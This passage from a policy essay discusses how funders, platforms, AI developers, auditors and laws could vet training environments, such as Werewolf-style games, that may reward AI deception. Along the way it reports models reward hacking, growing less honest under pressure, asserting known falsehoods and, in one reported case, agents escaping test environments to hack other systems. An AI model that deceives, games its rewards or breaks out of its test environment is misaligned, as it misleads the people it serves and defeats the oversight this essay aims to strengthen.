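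The committee that governs OpenEnv could make such measurements standard. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv* documentation lists its members, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Prime Intellect, Meta's PyTorch team and the vendors Mercor and Fleet AI. If they all required the measurements for their own collections, the rule would cover a good part of the open market.

Kaggle has more control over Werewolf in Game Arena than a platform that only stores code, because it can limit submissions and access to transcripts. But Google owns Kaggle and has models in the ranking, so outsiders would have reason to want a second opinion.

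### Reviews inside AI companies

An AI developer can see the private environments, the exact rewards, and the model before and after training, none of which a platform can see. The developer can also run the matched experiment that would settle whether a particular game makes a model less honest elsewhere.

Anthropic's publications show some of what one company checks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers training incentives when assessing whether a model might sabotage the company's work. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the safety report that accompanies the model, includes a review of training data in its alignment assessment. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, Anthropic also uses inoculation prompting in real training to stop undetected reward hacks from turning into something worse. The company evidently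 expects some hacks to get past its screening.

Other checks apply to the finished model. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is "less honest under pressure" than its recent models, and more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false. This disclosure is useful, but it doesn't show whether a particular environment caused the change. A company that found such a problem just before release might not want to repeat months of training to find out.

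Developers also have a stronger motive to prevent reward hacking than to prevent profitable lies. A hacked task wastes money, because a developer spends around $2,400 on computing for each task during training, according to one estimate that Barber and Denain quote. But a sales agent that has learned to exaggerate may look like a success, so people whose bonuses depend on the agent's performance should probably not be the ones who check environments for deception.

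A developer's purchasing power may be more useful than its internal review. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that, after incidents in other organisations' test environments, the company asked everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. A developer could set similar conditions for vendors, and refuse to buy any multi-agent environment unless the vendor has measured how much agents gain by deceiving. Vendors who depend on a few large customers would have to comply. These conditions would also cover exclusive environments, which funders, conferences and public platforms never see.

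### Outside auditors

Companies have begun to let outsiders check some of their safety claims. Anthropic (2025) asked METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to review its report on the risks from its own models, as a trial of "a potential future accountability process". Anthropic let METR read the passages removed from the public version and asked it to comment on whether removing them was appropriate. An auditor could inspect secret training environments on the same terms.

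METR has been willing to criticise a developer's safety argument. When it reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage, it agreed with the conclusion but called several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments (METR, 2026). It also said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. An auditor examining an environment before training would have no such record, so they would need to run tests.

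More audits of AI developers are planned. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Both deadlines come from the White House's voluntary accord of September 2026. Illinois law will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

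Neither the accord nor the Illinois law is specifically about training environments, but auditors could include them in their reviews. They could draw environments at random from a developer's latest training run and test each one with a scripted agent that lies. If 2% of the environments rewarded lying, a sample of 100 would have an 87% chance of including at least one ($1 - 0.98^{100}$). If only one in a thousand did, the chance would be about 10%. Random checks can estimate how common the problem is, but they would usually miss a single bad environment that the developer used heavily, so auditors should weight the sample by how much the developer used each environment in training.

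### What the law reaches

The European Union's AI Act bans companies from selling or deploying AI systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. The Act exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, as Starace and colleagues point out. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the Act also doesn't cover systems built only to study deception.

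The ban doesn't apply if a university trains a model to win at Werewolf and never releases it. It could apply if a company sells a shopping assistant trained on the same game, but only if the assistant deceives customers in a seriously harmful way. The law covers what the product does to people, so it gives nobody a reason to examine the game beforehand, except to avoid trouble later.

The limits of the research exemption are in dispute. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026) describes the Commission's questions to both companies after their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission would find it even harder to intervene over a training game whose agents never left the server.

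Disclosure laws don't come much closer to vetting environments. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), California already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027. A company could describe how it screens environments in its framework, but neither law requires it to list the environments or their rewards. The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Game transcripts might belong in that summary, but a reward rule, such as one that rewards a wolf player for surviving the vote, is harder to describe as content.

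A government could set up a review body like the one America's 2026 biology policy calls for, but for AI environments. The biology body's power comes from federal grants, so an AI version would need a law to reach private companies. It could copy the biology policy's audits of negative answers by rechecking a share of the environments whose developers reported no gain from deception, which would give developers a reason to check properly the first time.

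### Delay, cost and capture

Developers will object that review takes too long. Measuring both gains properly means training a free agent, an honest agent and a silent agent against several partner pools. With four pools and three repeats, one environment needs 36 training runs, and the 4,000 in OpenEnv's collection would need 144,000. But most entries in Hugging Face's catalogue are tasks for a single agent, such as coding, browsing and mazes, and wouldn't need this test. A platform could first ask a few questions about who the players are and what they can hide, then test with a scripted liar, and run the full measurement only on games that look troublesome. Stanford avoided some delay by reviewing proposals after they were chosen but before funds were released.

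The cost would still fall unevenly. A large company can hire staff to fill in forms, while a small safety group may have a single computer. Agarwal and colleagues ran all their Werewolf games on one workstation, and 36 training runs could easily have cost more than the original study. Rules that ignored this would discourage people who look for deception far more than those who profit from it. Platforms or funders should therefore pay for the measurements. Prime Intellect's smaller bounties suggest that outsiders will do simple jobs for a few hundred dollars, though computing would cost extra. A group that publishes only rules and code that anyone could rebuild should be able to skip the full test.

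Large companies might also shape the standards to suit themselves. Several members of OpenEnv's committee sell environments or train models on them, and the six companies in the White House accord will hire their own auditors. Publishing the measurements and the test partners would help, because outsiders could then rerun the test and show whether a company had picked unusually suspicious partners to make lying look pointless. Auditors can partly protect themselves by publishing their disagreements, as METR did.

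The most serious objection is that publication can't help with an environment that outsiders never see. Strict rules for open platforms could make this worse by leading developers to withhold games they would otherwise have shared. Purchasing conditions and audits can cover private environments, but both depend on the developer's cooperation unless the law requires them. Employees could also report problems, since California's law protects whistleblowers, but they would first have to recognise a problem. Someone who builds spreadsheet tasks may not think of a dishonest progress report as a hazard.

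### The right institution for each approach

People who want to grade deception research by risk, under a scheme called DRL, would start with funders. A grant panel can review a plan before anyone builds a deceptive system, and can make the safeguards for each level a condition of funding. Funders could handle most academic work, but a company that pays for its own research would have to follow DRL only if a government adopted it.

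Supporters of open deception games would prefer hosting platforms to do the vetting, because they want other researchers to find flaws after publication. A platform can attach labels, false-statement counts and a detector to a game without making anyone wait for permission. Supporters would probably accept an automatic test at upload, but not a panel that could keep a game private. They would also accept vetting by conferences, as long as reviewers ask for better evidence and don't demand secrecy.

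Only the companies that buy and build environments can replace a game's scoring before a model learns from it, so vetting meant mainly to change the rewards belongs with them. A buyer can also test the whole mixture of environments, which matters because an honest bargaining game may do little good in a collection where other tasks reward false reports. Requiring vetting in purchasing contracts seems the best place to begin, since it needs no new law and covers private environments. Auditors would then have to check that companies enforce the requirement, because a buyer that likes the results of a dishonest sales game has little reason to reject it.
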